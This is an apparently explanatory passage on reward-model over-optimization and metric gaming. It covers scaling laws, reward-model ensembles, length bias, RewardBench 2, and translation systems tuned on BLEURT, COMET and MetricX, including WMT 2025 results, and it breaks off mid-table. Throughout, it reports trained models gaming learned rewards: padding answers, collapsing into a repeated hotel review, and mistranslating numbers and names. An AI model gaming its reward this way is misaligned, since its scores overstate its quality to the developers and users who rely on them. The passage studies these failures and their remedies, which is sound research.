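Larger reward models were harder to over-optimize. As parameter count grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, so the peak was higher. For PPO, α stayed nearly constant, so the larger models helped by reducing over-optimization rather than by speeding up early gains.

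More data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, but the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

The researchers tried only two policy sizes, 1.2B and 6B. The 6B policy gained less from optimization because it started with a higher gold score, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

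They also tested the KL penalty that Stiennon and colleagues had used. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Collecting new ratings during training should help more, because the reward model can then learn from the policy's current outputs. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer divides the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same in every stage. Each doubling of k adds 0.69βd, so each additional stage adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues derived these shrinking gains from the formula and left the experiment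 to future work, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports them as a finding.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer should optimize with a given number of comparisons, M. They modelled the quality of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and proved that

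gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about the rest. The policy can do no better than choose the best relevant response among them, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log n) at most.

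With 50,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the second limit is log 1,001, or 6.9, so a KL divergence beyond 6.9 cannot raise the bound. Ten times as many comparisons would move this limit to 9.2 but raise the largest possible gain by only about 15%. In experiments with a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. Developers usually do not know p, so the bound is more useful for understanding diminishing returns than for choosing a KL value. It levels off and does not describe the decline that follows.

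Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but this does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold score, and that it has half the error of a quadratic curve.

### What a synthetic judge leaves out

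Comparing a proxy with a gold model measures how poorly the proxy reproduces the gold model's scores, but not whether those scores are right. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that real raters may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and that policies can exploit this too. Their riddle is a small example of the same problem. With 30,000 samples, the proxy chose an answer about a pothole, which counted as an improvement in the experiment because the gold model scored it at 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge answer.

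The gold model and the proxies may also make similar mistakes, because Gao and colleagues built them all on the same family of language models. A shared error never appears as a gap between their scores, so the experiment could understate over-optimization. The gold model's labels also contained none of the random disagreement found in human ratings. The formulas are good evidence for the general shape of the curve, which also matches the one Stiennon and colleagues found with human raters, but the fitted constants may not apply to a system trained on human ratings.

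### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, exploiting several at once should be harder than exploiting one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7B gold model. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, then combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a disagreement penalty equal to a constant times the variance.

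Suppose one faulty reward model gives a bad text 6 points and the other four each give it 1 point. A better text gets 1.5 points from all five.

| Rule | Bad text | Better text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The mean favours the bad text, and the other two rules favour the better one. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious rules prevented over-optimization even when the researchers deliberately reversed 25% of the labels, but the mean did not prevent it with those labels. PPO also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent over-optimization. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse.

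Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after testing ensembles on human comparisons, including those from the Reddit summaries. For each model size, they trained 25 reward models from five language models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. The pairwise loss does not fix the overall level of the scores, so they made the models' scores comparable by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero.

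On held-out Reddit comparisons, their 3B reward models agreed with raters 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between models. When two models with different pretraining chose from the same 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models that score about the same in meta-evaluation can therefore lead to quite different outputs.

Ensembles helped, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-N selection, a larger reward model scored the summary chosen by such an ensemble higher than the original model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. The researchers used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as a second judge. It detected more over-optimization in the PPO policies than the larger reward model did, probably because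 the larger reward model had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble and shared some of its errors. Checking a policy with a second reward model trained on the same data may therefore give a result that is too favourable.

An ensemble of reward models does not help when all its members make the same mistake. After PPO training with an ensemble, summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. On a chatbot task, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

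The two studies may disagree because they measured different errors. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, and ensembles are good at reducing the effect of random errors. Their gold model was also trained on human preferences. If it scored long answers higher, a proxy with the same bias counted as correct in the experiment. In human data, a preference for length can bias every member of the ensemble in the same direction.

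### How much of the gain is length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's reward improvement comes from longer answers. They trained 7B language models on three sets of comparisons: human judgments of long answers to questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). They grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared average rewards within each range. The overall average can rise because the policy writes more 200-token answers, even if those answers score no higher than 200-token answers did before training.

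They also replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The win rates in the table are against the model before PPO training, with language models simulating the human judges.

| Data | Tokens before and after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
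| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward that ignored the content of the answers was about as useful as one learned from tens of thousands of comparisons. The 2% share not due to length on WebGPT is less certain than it looks, because training changed the lengths so much that few length groups contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. On Stack Exchange, the original answers were already near the maximum length, so the policy had less to gain by writing longer ones.

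Even if the simulated judges favour long answers, that does not fully explain the results. The longest of eight answers sampled from the original model had a win rate of only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from the policies trained on the length reward. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages padding and repetition, so a policy that must write more learns to add description.

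Corrections for length had mixed results. Rescaling the rewards during PPO cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers won 49% of comparisons with the standard policy's, so the extra length had added almost nothing. On RLCD, the same change produced answers that won only 41%. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers were not preferred more often than shorter ones lowered the reward model's agreement with human choices from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. For direct alignment methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

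Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7B policy kept most of its lead after the correction for length, so its summaries were not better only because they were longer. But the results show that reward, and even win rate, can rise because summaries get longer, which doesn't require a reward model.

### Benchmark scores and results in training

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of responses with known rankings. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this accuracy predicts the model's usefulness. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

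The benchmark predicted success in best-of-N selection well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The models' average benchmark scores correlated with their average results on these tasks at 0.87.

The benchmark was much less informative for PPO. The researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3, an 8B policy that averaged 54.1 on a set of tests before training. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped when their developers had built them on a different model from the policy. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for training Tulu 3, even though those two models derive from the same base model.

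Best-of-16 selection has a KL divergence of only about 1.8, so the reward model scores ordinary outputs, much like those in a benchmark. PPO can move the policy much farther, and accuracy on other models' outputs may then be misleading, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. PPO also learns from the size of the differences between scores, while best-of-N depends only on which response ranks first. A reward model that ranks responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, as ADEM did with chatbot replies, can therefore work well for best-of-N but poorly for PPO. Reward models that reason better as evaluators are not necessarily harder to over-optimize, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

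The PPO comparison probably also misses some over-optimization. Malik and colleagues reported the best version of each policy saved during training, so any later decline does not appear in their results. They also measured success with test questions rather than human raters. They recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from the policy's own family, instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

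## Translation systems tuned to please BLEURT and COMET

Translation developers can optimize their systems for the same learned metrics they use to evaluate them. When Google researchers used BLEURT to choose among candidate translations, professional translators found fewer errors in the results. But in later studies, translations chosen with COMET contained more wrong numbers and names, and a system trained to maximize its BLEURT score translated more than a third of its test sentences as praise for a hotel.

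### How COMET scores a translation

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, introduced a metric that compares a translation with both its source and a reference. They worked at Unbabel, a translation company. Their metric uses XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on text in many languages, to encode the source, the translation and the reference separately. For each text, COMET averages the vectors from the model's layers, using learned weights, and then averages over the tokens. This leaves one vector per text: s for the source, h for the translation and r for the reference. COMET combines them into a longer vector:

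x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors position by position. If the translation and the reference have identical vectors, the last part is all zeros. A small neural network turns x into a score, and training minimizes the squared error.

Rei and colleagues trained two models of this kind. One learned from 173,000 translations that people had corrected, and predicted how much editing each needed. The other learned from 12,000 customer support messages with MQM scores. They also trained a ranking model on pairs from the WMT contests of 2017 and 2018, in which raters had scored translation h⁺ above translation h⁻ of the same source. Its loss is

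loss = max(0, d(s, h⁺) − d(s, h⁻) + ε) + max(0, d(r, h⁺) − d(r, h⁻) + ε)

where d is the distance between two vectors. The loss reaches zero once the better translation is closer than the worse one to both the source and the reference, by at least the margin ε.

On English–German translations from 2019, the ranking model reached a tau of 0.427, compared with 0.363 for BERTScore and 0.248 for BLEU. On translations into English, it agreed with raters better than BLEURT did for five of seven languages. Including the source text helped most in translation directions the model had not been trained on. When the researchers trained only on translations out of English, adding the source raised tau by 0.02 to 0.05 for those directions and by 0.11 to 0.16 for translations into English.

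### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A translation model gives a probability to every possible translation. Systems usually look for a highly probable one with beam search, which builds several translations word by word and keeps the most probable ones at each step. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric instead:

1. The system samples a set of candidate translations.
2. The metric scores each candidate several times, with a different candidate as the reference each time.
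3. The system outputs the candidate with the highest average score.

As a formula, the system chooses the candidate h that maximizes

(1/|S|) Σ u(h, r), summed over all r in S

where S is the set of candidates that serve as references and u is the metric. If the samples vary in the way that human translations vary, this average estimates how well h would score against a human reference that nobody has written yet.

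The table shows an invented example with three candidates. It leaves out comparisons of a candidate with itself.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The bridge opened to traffic in 1932 | – | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.775 |
| B: The bridge was opened for traffic in 1932 | 0.85 | – | 0.68 | 0.765 |
| C: The bridge opened for traffic in 1923 | 0.70 | 0.68 | – | 0.690 |

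The system outputs A. It rejects C because C gives a different year from the other two, so the method can filter out errors that appear in only a few samples.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. For 1,000 candidates, BLEURT computes a million scores per sentence. COMET takes less computation because it encodes each text separately, so a program can encode every candidate once and repeat only the small final step for each pair. A reference-free metric computes one score per candidate, so the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-N selection.

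### Fewer errors in less probable translations

In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Google researchers sampled 1,000 candidate translations for each sentence of a 2021 news test and applied MBR decoding with several metrics. Professional translators then marked errors using MQM. The table gives the English–German results. Lower error scores are better, and the BLEURT column uses version 0.2.

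| Method | BLEU | BLEURT | Log probability | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | −11.5 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | −11.2 | 1.855 |
| MBR with YiSi-1 | 34.2 | 71.6 | −11.4 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | −18.7 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | −24.4 | 1.661 |
| Human translator | 31.5 | 75.6 | −38.0 | 0.388 |

Both versions of BLEURT led to significantly better translations than beam search. With version 0.2, the number of major errors in which a term did not suit its context fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions fell from 18 to 7. In German-to-English translation, the error score fell from 0.345 to 0.272, but the translators had found few errors to begin with, and the difference was not significant.

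The log probabilities imply that a typical translation chosen with BLEURT 0.2 was about 400,000 times less probable under the model than the beam search output, and the human translation was even less probable. Beam search tends to produce common, literal wording, which is also more likely to match the reference word for word. BLEU therefore fell by almost 9 points even though the translations improved, and a developer relying on it would have rejected the better system.

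BLEURT, however, overstated the improvement. It scored the translations selected with it higher than the human translation, 79.0 against 75.6, although the professionals gave the selected translations more than four times as many penalty points.

The gain also depended on the translation model. With a smaller model, MBR decoding raised the BLEURT score by 0.8 points, but professional ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 to 3.55, probably because the model's samples were too poor to replace human references. Selecting translations with reference-free versions of COMET lowered ratings even with the larger model, from 4.47 with beam search to 4.05 and 3.44, and some of the selected translations were unrelated to the source. MBR decoding is less likely to select such outliers, because a candidate unlike all the others usually gets a low average score.

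### Wrong numbers and names

That protection fails if the metric hardly penalizes a particular error. In the bridge example, the metric took off 0.20 for a wrong year. If it took off only 0.02, C would score 0.88 against A and 0.86 against B. Its average of 0.87 would be higher than A's 0.865 and B's 0.855, because A and B are each worded more like C than like each other. The system would output the wrong year, 1923, even though two of its three samples had the right one.

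Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that translations selected with COMET had more wrong numbers than those selected with BLEU or chrF++, a variant of chrF. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence between English and German and used each metric to select one. In one case, a musician left his band in 1970 in the source and the reference, but in 1980 in the translation selected with COMET. They then checked the whole test for number errors and removed false alarms by hand. About 4.4% of the numbers were wrong with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with a version of COMET trained on direct assessments, and 16.6% with one trained on MQM scores.

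The researchers altered one detail at a time in the human references to measure how heavily COMET penalized each kind of error. The score from the version trained on direct assessments fell by an average of 0.037 when they changed a number, 0.068 when they changed a name, and 0.232 when they changed a random noun. Replacing the reference with another correct human translation moved the score up or down by an average of 0.111. A difference in wording between two good translations could therefore affect the score much more than a wrong number.

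An earlier WMT test did not reveal this weakness. COMET usually scored a correct translation above a copy with swapped numbers, but the copy differed in nothing else, so even a tiny penalty ranked them correctly. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so the size of the penalty matters.

Amrhein and Sennrich suspected that errors in numbers and names were too rare in COMET's training data. They added about 61,000 translations with altered numbers and names to the original 640,000 examples and lowered the human scores of the altered ones. The largest reduction worked best but only partly fixed the problem. For German–English, a measure of how well the numbers in the output matched those in the source rose from 90.3% to 92.7%, compared with 93.9% for selection with BLEU and 95.9% for beam search. Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that XLM-RoBERTa gives different numbers very similar vectors,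 which further training cannot easily undo.

Retraining changed COMET's system-level correlation with raters on the 2020 WMT data by no more than 0.006 on average. The original and retrained metrics would therefore look almost the same in ordinary meta-evaluation, even though the retrained one penalized wrong numbers several times as heavily. The study covered only one metric and one language pair, and its translation model was not among the strongest of its time. A better model would produce fewer wrong numbers for COMET to miss.

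### A hotel review for every source

Minimum risk training uses the metric to change the translation model itself. The model learns to minimize

risk = Σ P(ŷ | x) Δ(ŷ, y)

Here P is the model's probability of translating source x as ŷ, and Δ measures how far ŷ falls short of the reference y according to the metric. In practice, the sum covers a few candidates per sentence. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. Their expected score is 0.63, so training makes the second candidate more probable and the other two less so.

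In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models in the usual way, then applied minimum risk training with six metrics in turn. When they optimized an English–German model for BLEURT-20, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. The model had learned to produce a German text praising a hotel's location and staff, including the nonsense word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). Two nearly identical versions of this text made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. The model's output had about the same entropy as sentences picked at random from a set of 96.

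A perfect translation scores about 1 on BLEURT. The hotel text scored 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

BLEU gives a score of zero to any text that shares no words with the reference, so it cannot fail in this way. BLEURT is a regression model with no such rule, so it must learn from examples that unrelated texts should score low. The random strings in BLEURT-20's training data could cover only a tiny part of all possible wrong answers. Minimum risk training searches for outputs that score highly, so it can find wrong answers that the training data did not cover.

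Yan and colleagues trace the hotel text to the translation model's training data, which contained many hotel reviews. This explains why the model could easily produce such a sentence, but not why BLEURT scored it so highly. They suggest that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias, but they did not test this directly. Optimizing for BLEURT caused translations from English into German and Chinese to collapse, while translations into English stayed normal.

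Metrics that use no human ratings can also fail this way. Optimizing for BARTScore, which scores a text by its probability under a language model, led to translations that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over. Optimizing for COMET did not cause a collapse, although BLEU fell by 15% on English–German. The researchers point out that their method finds a flaw only when other metrics do not share it.

They tested two remedies on the English–German model. One mixes minimum risk training with ordinary training on human translations:

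loss = λ × (minimum risk loss) + (1 − λ) × (ordinary loss)

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable and the learned metrics improved. Like the KL penalty used for the summarizer, the ordinary loss discourages outputs that were very improbable before tuning. The other remedy was to optimize for two metrics at once. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET stopped the repetition and raised COMET scores. But the researchers judged these remedies only with automatic metrics, so although they showed that the collapse had gone, they did not test whether people would find the translations better.

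### Checking with a different metric

Developers often try to avoid inflated scores by optimizing for one metric and evaluating with another. This works only if the two metrics make different mistakes. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this assumption with human ratings in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and used many metrics to select among them. They compared the selected translations with those from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Professional raters marked errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs.

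Selecting translations with a single learned metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding, and in four cases the result was significantly worse. Checking the result with a second metric can be misleading. Raters judged the translations selected by MetricX-QE, a reference-free metric from Google, to be worse than the greedy ones, but XCOMET-XXL, a large relative of COMET, scored them higher (84.4 against 82.3), as did several other learned metrics. BLEURT and COMET-22 scored them lower, consistent with the raters' judgment (75.6 against 77.3 for BLEURT and 84.4 against 85.2 for COMET-22).

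In one Chinese example, a seller says that an order has not been shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Selecting a translation with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL gave a fluent version in which the seller doesn't "have it in stock yet". COMET-22 and a related reference-free metric scored this version below the translation from greedy decoding.

This study seems to contradict the earlier success with BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the older gains came largely from better fluency and style, while newer models' translations are already fluent. In their data, selecting translations with a single metric generally improved fluency in widely used languages but reduced accuracy for most language pairs. The two studies also tested different metrics. Raters in the newer study did not see translations selected with BLEURT, although BLEURT's correlations with their ratings gave no reason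 to expect much better results. Only one person rated each translation, so individual comparisons are uncertain.

An ensemble of metrics did better. The researchers ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics, including BLEU and chrF, and chose the one with the best average rank. Raters found significantly fewer errors in these translations than in the greedy ones. The ensemble combined learned metrics with metrics not trained on human ratings, unlike ensembles of reward models trained on the same comparisons, whose members often made the same errors.

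Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem metric interference. They used COMET to choose among 20 English–Chinese translations of each sentence. The COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, a gain that would normally mean people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Scores on two other learned metrics, CometKiwi and MetricX, also improved, but chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. In the 2024 WMT contest, a system from Unbabel that used COMET in this way came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human ratings.

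Using word overlap instead does not solve the problem, because BLEU also fell when tuning for BLEURT had improved the translations. Pombal and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy to compare how well metrics ranked the Unbabel system against its competitors. COMET scored 0.828, even though the system had selected translations for high COMET scores. MetricX scored 0.822 and chrF only 0.596, so replacing COMET with another single metric would not have helped.

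The researchers' own correction, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET's score from the scores of other metrics, using translations that no metric has selected. It then replaces COMET's score for the suspect system with the predicted one, which is lower if COMET's score is unusually high but the other metrics' scores are not. MintAdjust needs no human ratings, but accuracy stayed at 0.828 overall and rose only from 0.678 to 0.685 against the strongest systems. Other combinations of metrics and training systems reached up to 0.866, but the researchers compared them on the same test data, so that figure may be too optimistic.

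### Learned metrics as rewards in 2026

Developers still tune and evaluate with the same metric. For example, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, used COMET to decide which translations their model should learn to prefer, then reported mainly COMET scores. Reinforcement learning against a single metric also still produces poor translations that score well. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that training on COMET or CometKiwi alone made a model write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source, and that BLEU fell rapidly while the reward stayed high. The model's developers added BLEU to the reward. *Mending the Holes* (2026) lists similar failures of MetricX.

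Google's TranslateGemma is a better test of current practice because it combines several rewards and has a human evaluation. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), its developers first trained Gemma 3, an openly available language model, on human translations and on synthetic ones, each chosen with MetricX from 128 candidates. They then applied reinforcement learning with five rewards: a reference-free version of MetricX, a model that marks errors as MQM raters do, chrF, a language model that marks unnatural phrases, and a general reward model for other tasks.

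On a test with 55 language pairs, the MetricX error score of the largest model (27 billion parameters) fell 24%, from 4.04 to 3.09, and improved for every pair. Its COMET-22 score, which was not among the rewards, also rose, from 83.1 to 84.4. Professional translators then marked errors in ten language pairs from the 2025 WMT data. The table gives the resulting MQM error scores, where lower is better.

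| Language pair | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
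| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

The 27B model improved on seven of the ten pairs, so most of the gain was real, but the average improvement of about 9% was smaller than MetricX scores had suggested. For English–German, errors fell by 27% as measured by MetricX, but the translators found no improvement. Japanese–English got worse because the model mistranslated more names, although it made fewer errors of other kinds. Amrhein and Sennrich had found COMET too lenient on names, and the rewards used here may have a similar weakness, but the report does not test this.

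The metrics were more misleading about the smaller model. MetricX and COMET-22 scored TranslateGemma 12B above the original Gemma 3 27B, but the translators found more errors in the smaller model's output for seven of the ten language pairs and fewer for two. The automatic and human evaluations used different texts and languages, which may explain part of the disagreement.

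## WMT 2025: when older metrics beat trained ones

In the 2025 WMT contest, metrics that compare a translation with a reference by fixed rules agreed with raters better than metrics trained on human ratings. The organizers, Lavie and colleagues, were surprised because trained metrics had done well in recent years. According to Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, the two strongest reference-based metrics in 2024 were the trained metrics XCOMET and MetricX-24. Part of the explanation for the 2025 result is that developers had tuned some of the translation systems on trained metrics.

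### How the newer trained metrics work

XCOMET is a relative of COMET trained to give an overall score and to find the passages that MQM raters had marked as errors. It can use the source, the reference or both, and its largest version has 10.7 billion parameters.

MetricX-25 is Google's entry for 2025. Google turned the language model Gemma 3 12B into a regression model, which outputs a score instead of text, and then trained it on WMT ratings in two stages.

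The first stage used direct assessments, normalized to show how far each score lies from the average. In the usual method, a score of 75 becomes +1 if the rater averages 60 with a standard deviation of 15, but −1 if the rater averages 80 with a standard deviation of 5. This removes differences in how strictly people rate, but the scores are no longer on a fixed scale.

The second stage restored a fixed scale by converting the original direct assessments to MQM's range of 0 to 25 penalty points and mixing them with MQM scores. A direct assessment of 75 becomes 6.25, close to the 6 points for one major and one minor error. Each training example had a label for its rating type, so the model could learn to predict either one. This was useful in 2025, when raters used MQM for two language pairs and ESA, which ends with a score from 0 to 100, for the other fourteen.

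ReMedy, a metric Tan and Monz introduced in 2025, treats translation evaluation as reward modelling. It is trained on pairs of translations with different human ratings, using a pairwise loss like the one Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, but after training it scores one translation at a time.

Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, in *PEAR* (2026), trained a metric that reads two translations of a source together and predicts which is better and by how much. If raters gave the translations 80 and 65, the target is 15 points in favour of the first. An extra term in the loss encourages the prediction to change sign when the translations swap places, so that the metric doesn't favour whichever comes first. On the 2024 WMT data, PEAR agreed with raters better than closely matched metrics that score one translation at a time. But comparing every pair among 20 translations of one source takes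 190 comparisons, while an ordinary metric needs only 20 scores.

### A harder test

The organizers deliberately made the 2025 test difficult by using a program that estimates from the source alone how hard a text is to translate, and keeping the harder texts. The test included short stories, news, social media posts and uncorrected automatic transcripts of speech. Most segments were as long as a paragraph. The languages included Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri (spoken in India and Nepal) and Maasai (spoken in Kenya and Tanzania), for which metric developers had few or no ratings.

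Raters judged only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most, to avoid spending time on nearly identical translations. The organizers measured these differences with chrF, which may have given chrF a small advantage because it can distinguish translations only when their characters differ.

At the segment level, the organizers used a form of pairwise accuracy that accounts for ties. For two translations of the same source, a metric gets credit if it orders them as the rater did, or if it ties them where the rater gave equal scores. Most metrics produce long decimals that almost never match exactly, so the calculation treats two scores as equal if they differ by less than a threshold set separately for each metric. At the system level, the organizers used soft pairwise accuracy. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references.

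| Metric | How it works | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | Shared characters | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | Shared words | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings | 0.530 | 0.711 |
| COMETKiwi | Trained on ratings, reference-free | 0.484 | 0.526 |
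| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted language model | 0.352 | 0.833 |

Even BLEU, from 2002, did better than both MetricX-25 and COMET-22. A version of MetricX-25 that uses the reference did slightly better than the main entry, with 0.539 and 0.727, but still did worse than all the older metrics in the table.

The differences at the segment level are small. YiSi-1's 0.558 is equivalent to ordering 69% of the untied pairs correctly, and MetricX-25's 0.530 to ordering 66%, assuming a metric that never predicts a tie. Such a metric could score at most 0.81, and would score about 0.40 if it ordered pairs at random, because raters tied about 19% of pairs. The score of one of the organizers' baselines, 0.193, implies this tie rate, since the baseline uses only the source and therefore gives every translation of it the same score.

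Claude 4 scored lower than random ordering would, although it was among the best at ranking systems. A likely reason is that language models tend to give round numbers, so many translations get the same score and count as ties. Coarse scores can still separate two systems once they are averaged over hundreds of segments.

The trained metrics were much further behind at the system level. Averaging removes most random errors, so MetricX-25 and COMET-22 probably made consistent errors that favoured some systems.

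### A different measure and shorter texts

To check whether soft pairwise accuracy had caused the result, the organizers first recalculated the system-level results with ordinary pairwise accuracy. The order of the metrics hardly changed, with chrF scoring 0.783, MetricX-25 0.705 and COMET-22 0.701. A contest with 20 systems has 190 pairs, so COMET-22 would get about 57 of them wrong and chrF about 41.

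Text length is another possible cause, because earlier WMT ratings mostly covered shorter segments. One entry, SEGALE-QE, tried to address this by splitting the source and the translation into sentences, matching them up and scoring each match with MetricX. A sentence that is missing from the translation or has no counterpart in the source gets 25 points, the worst score. The final score is the average.

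Splitting the texts did not close the gap. SEGALE-QE scored 0.509 at the segment level and 0.654 at the system level, compared with 0.524 and 0.681 for the reference-free version of MetricX-25. On the two language pairs without references, SEGALE-QE did better at ranking systems, scoring 0.632 against 0.594. These results are only weak evidence that length was not the problem, because matching sentences can go wrong and a metric that sees one sentence at a time loses the context.

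### Metrics that lack the information they need

The organizers also included two "sentinel" metrics, which are models trained on WMT ratings but deliberately lack information that a good metric needs. Sentinel-src receives only the source text. Sentinel-cand receives only the translation, so it can measure fluency but not accuracy.

Lavie and colleagues noted that both sentinel metrics ranked low, as they should. Sentinel-src scored 0.509 at the system level, about the same as guessing. But sentinel-cand did better than COMETKiwi at both levels, even though it cannot check a translation against its source as COMETKiwi can. It scored 0.572 against COMETKiwi's 0.526 for systems and 0.494 against 0.484 for segments.

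The comparison was similar for English–Italian and English–Maasai, which had no references. On these pairs, sentinel-cand ranked systems slightly better than MetricX-25 (0.593 against 0.583), but MetricX-25 was better on segments (0.514 against 0.492). A prompt-based metric using GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.764 on systems. These results suggest that reference-free trained metrics gained little from the source when ranking systems in 2025, though two language pairs are too few for firm conclusions.

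The test also included sets of deliberately tricky examples, which confirmed that current metrics can give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. One would expect this error from a metric that relies mainly on fluency.

### Systems tuned on learned metrics

Some developers in the contest had used automatic metrics to train their translation systems, for example as part of the reward. To measure the effect, the organizers recalculated the system-level results using only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned this way, most of which were general-purpose language models and public translation services.

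| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
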